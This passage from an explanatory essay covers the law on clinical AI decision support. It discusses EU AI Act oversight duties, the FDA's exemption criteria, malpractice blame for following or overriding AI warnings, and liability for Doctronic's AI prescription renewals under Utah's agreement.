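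Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act requires confirmation by two people only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. A screening programme like MASAI's could therefore probably comply with a single radiologist. But the software has already assigned the image to one reader, and that radiologist can overrule only the marks on it, so a careful programme would also let the radiologist ask for a second reader.

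These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting patients in emergency care. Meanwhile, makers of medical software must still follow the EU's existing rules for medical devices, which require evidence of safety and performance but have no equivalent of Article 14's list.

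### When US law treats advice as a device

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device at all. If it is, the FDA can require evidence before it goes on sale. A 2016 law exempts some decision support, and the FDA's 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
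2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A simple interaction checker can meet all four conditions. It can show the doctor that the patient takes warfarin, name the antibiotic and cite the evidence that the combination causes bleeding. The software in MASAI fails the first condition because it analyzes images.

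Under the fourth condition, the clinician's understanding matters legally. The guidance recommends telling clinicians what data the software used, how it reached its recommendation and what information was missing. It treats software for urgent decisions differently, because a clinician in an emergency may have no time to check the recommendation.

The condition has a weakness similar to Article 14's, because it depends on whether clinicians can review the advice. In the experiments with planted errors, clinicians who could review it often missed what was wrong. The condition may also reward makers for adding explanations, though in some studies explanations did not make clinicians more accurate. Meeting the condition is not evidence that a product is safe, but having it is still better than having none, because clinicians who can't see the reasons for the advice have little chance of finding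 a mistake in them.

A chatbot that renews a prescription by itself doesn't fit the exemption, because no professional receives its advice. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told the Inquirer that the system falls under the FDA's authority. The executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and the newspaper describes the agency's approach as hands-off. Utah's agreement can't settle whether the FDA has authority, because it waives only state rules.

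### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Suppose a system warns a doctor not to give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient on warfarin, the doctor overrides the warning, and the patient bleeds. A lawyer can point to the record, which shows that the doctor saw the warning and dismissed it. Now suppose the doctor follows the warning, and the patient dies of an infection that only this antibiotic would have treated. A lawyer can argue that a competent doctor would have seen that the warning didn't suit this case. In US malpractice law, both claims depend largely on what a reasonable doctor would have done, and there is still little agreement on how a reasonable doctor treats advice from AI.

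Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, about such worries. The researchers showed them a mock-up of an AI system that recommends drug doses and asked what mistakes it and its users might make. They left legal risk out of their questions so as not to suggest the answers.

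The physicians interviewed thought their own clinical judgement was still the best protection for patients and for themselves. But they feared they or their colleagues would default to the AI's answer in a fast-moving hospital. They were also unsure how they should change their note-keeping and how to tell others about a suspected error. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are among physicians.

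Mansi and Riedl describe two opposite reactions to legal risk. Physicians who expect blame for ignoring AI may hesitate to use their own judgement. Those who expect to be responsible whatever the AI recommends may disregard it altogether and lose the benefit of good advice. Physicians' beliefs about the law matter here as much as the law itself. Earlier research cited in the paper found that doctors often misjudge their legal risk and that policy changes do little to alter their perception of it.

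A small calculation shows how far such fears could distort decisions. Say a doctor thinks that a recommendation has a probability *p* of being right. Following it brings blame *F* if it is wrong, and overriding it brings blame *R* if it was right. A doctor who cared only about blame would follow the advice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If a doctor expects three times as much blame for overriding advice as for following it, the threshold for accepting advice is 25%, so they would accept some advice that they thought was probably wrong. If following brings three times as much blame, they would reject advice unless they were more than 75% sure of it. Real doctors also care about their patients, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. The law would do least damage if blame matched the harm expected from each choice.

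Assertive systems probably make doctors more afraid to override them. A passive notice may leave no sign that the doctor read it, whereas a soft stop records the warning, the response and often a reason. That record can also protect a doctor who wrote down a good reason. However, if most of the warnings are false, a doctor may have to defend one dismissal out of thousands, and a jury would see only that one. Hospitals that keep such records should also track how often each alert is wrong, since judging whether an override was reasonable requires those figures.

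Dividing the work differently also changes who is exposed to blame. In a programme like MASAI's, a radiologist who reads alone and misses a cancer has no second reader to share the responsibility, even though the hospital chose the software that removed the second reader. With g-AMIE, the supervising physician remains accountable for a plan based on an interview they did not conduct. It seems unfair to put all the blame on that physician if the clinic allowed them only a minute or two to review each draft.

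Utah's agreement deals with part of this problem. Each renewal needs a named prescriber, and the state promises not to discipline a physician who only lends their name to the AI's renewals, without contact with the patient. It also won't take action against Doctronic for letting AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices involved. So once physicians stop approving each renewal, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never seen the case and whose licence was not at risk.

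It is unclear whether the company would then owe the patient what a doctor owes. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But insurance pays only if someone is liable. A court might judge the chatbot as it would a doctor, by asking whether it took reasonable care, or as a product, by asking whether it was defective. The EU has gone further towards the second approach. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so a patient injured by a defect can claim compensation from the maker without proving carelessness. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, which is hard when it is wrong only occasionally and nobody can say exactly why.

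American courts have barely begun to address these questions. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said the courts have not worked out the company's responsibility "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".
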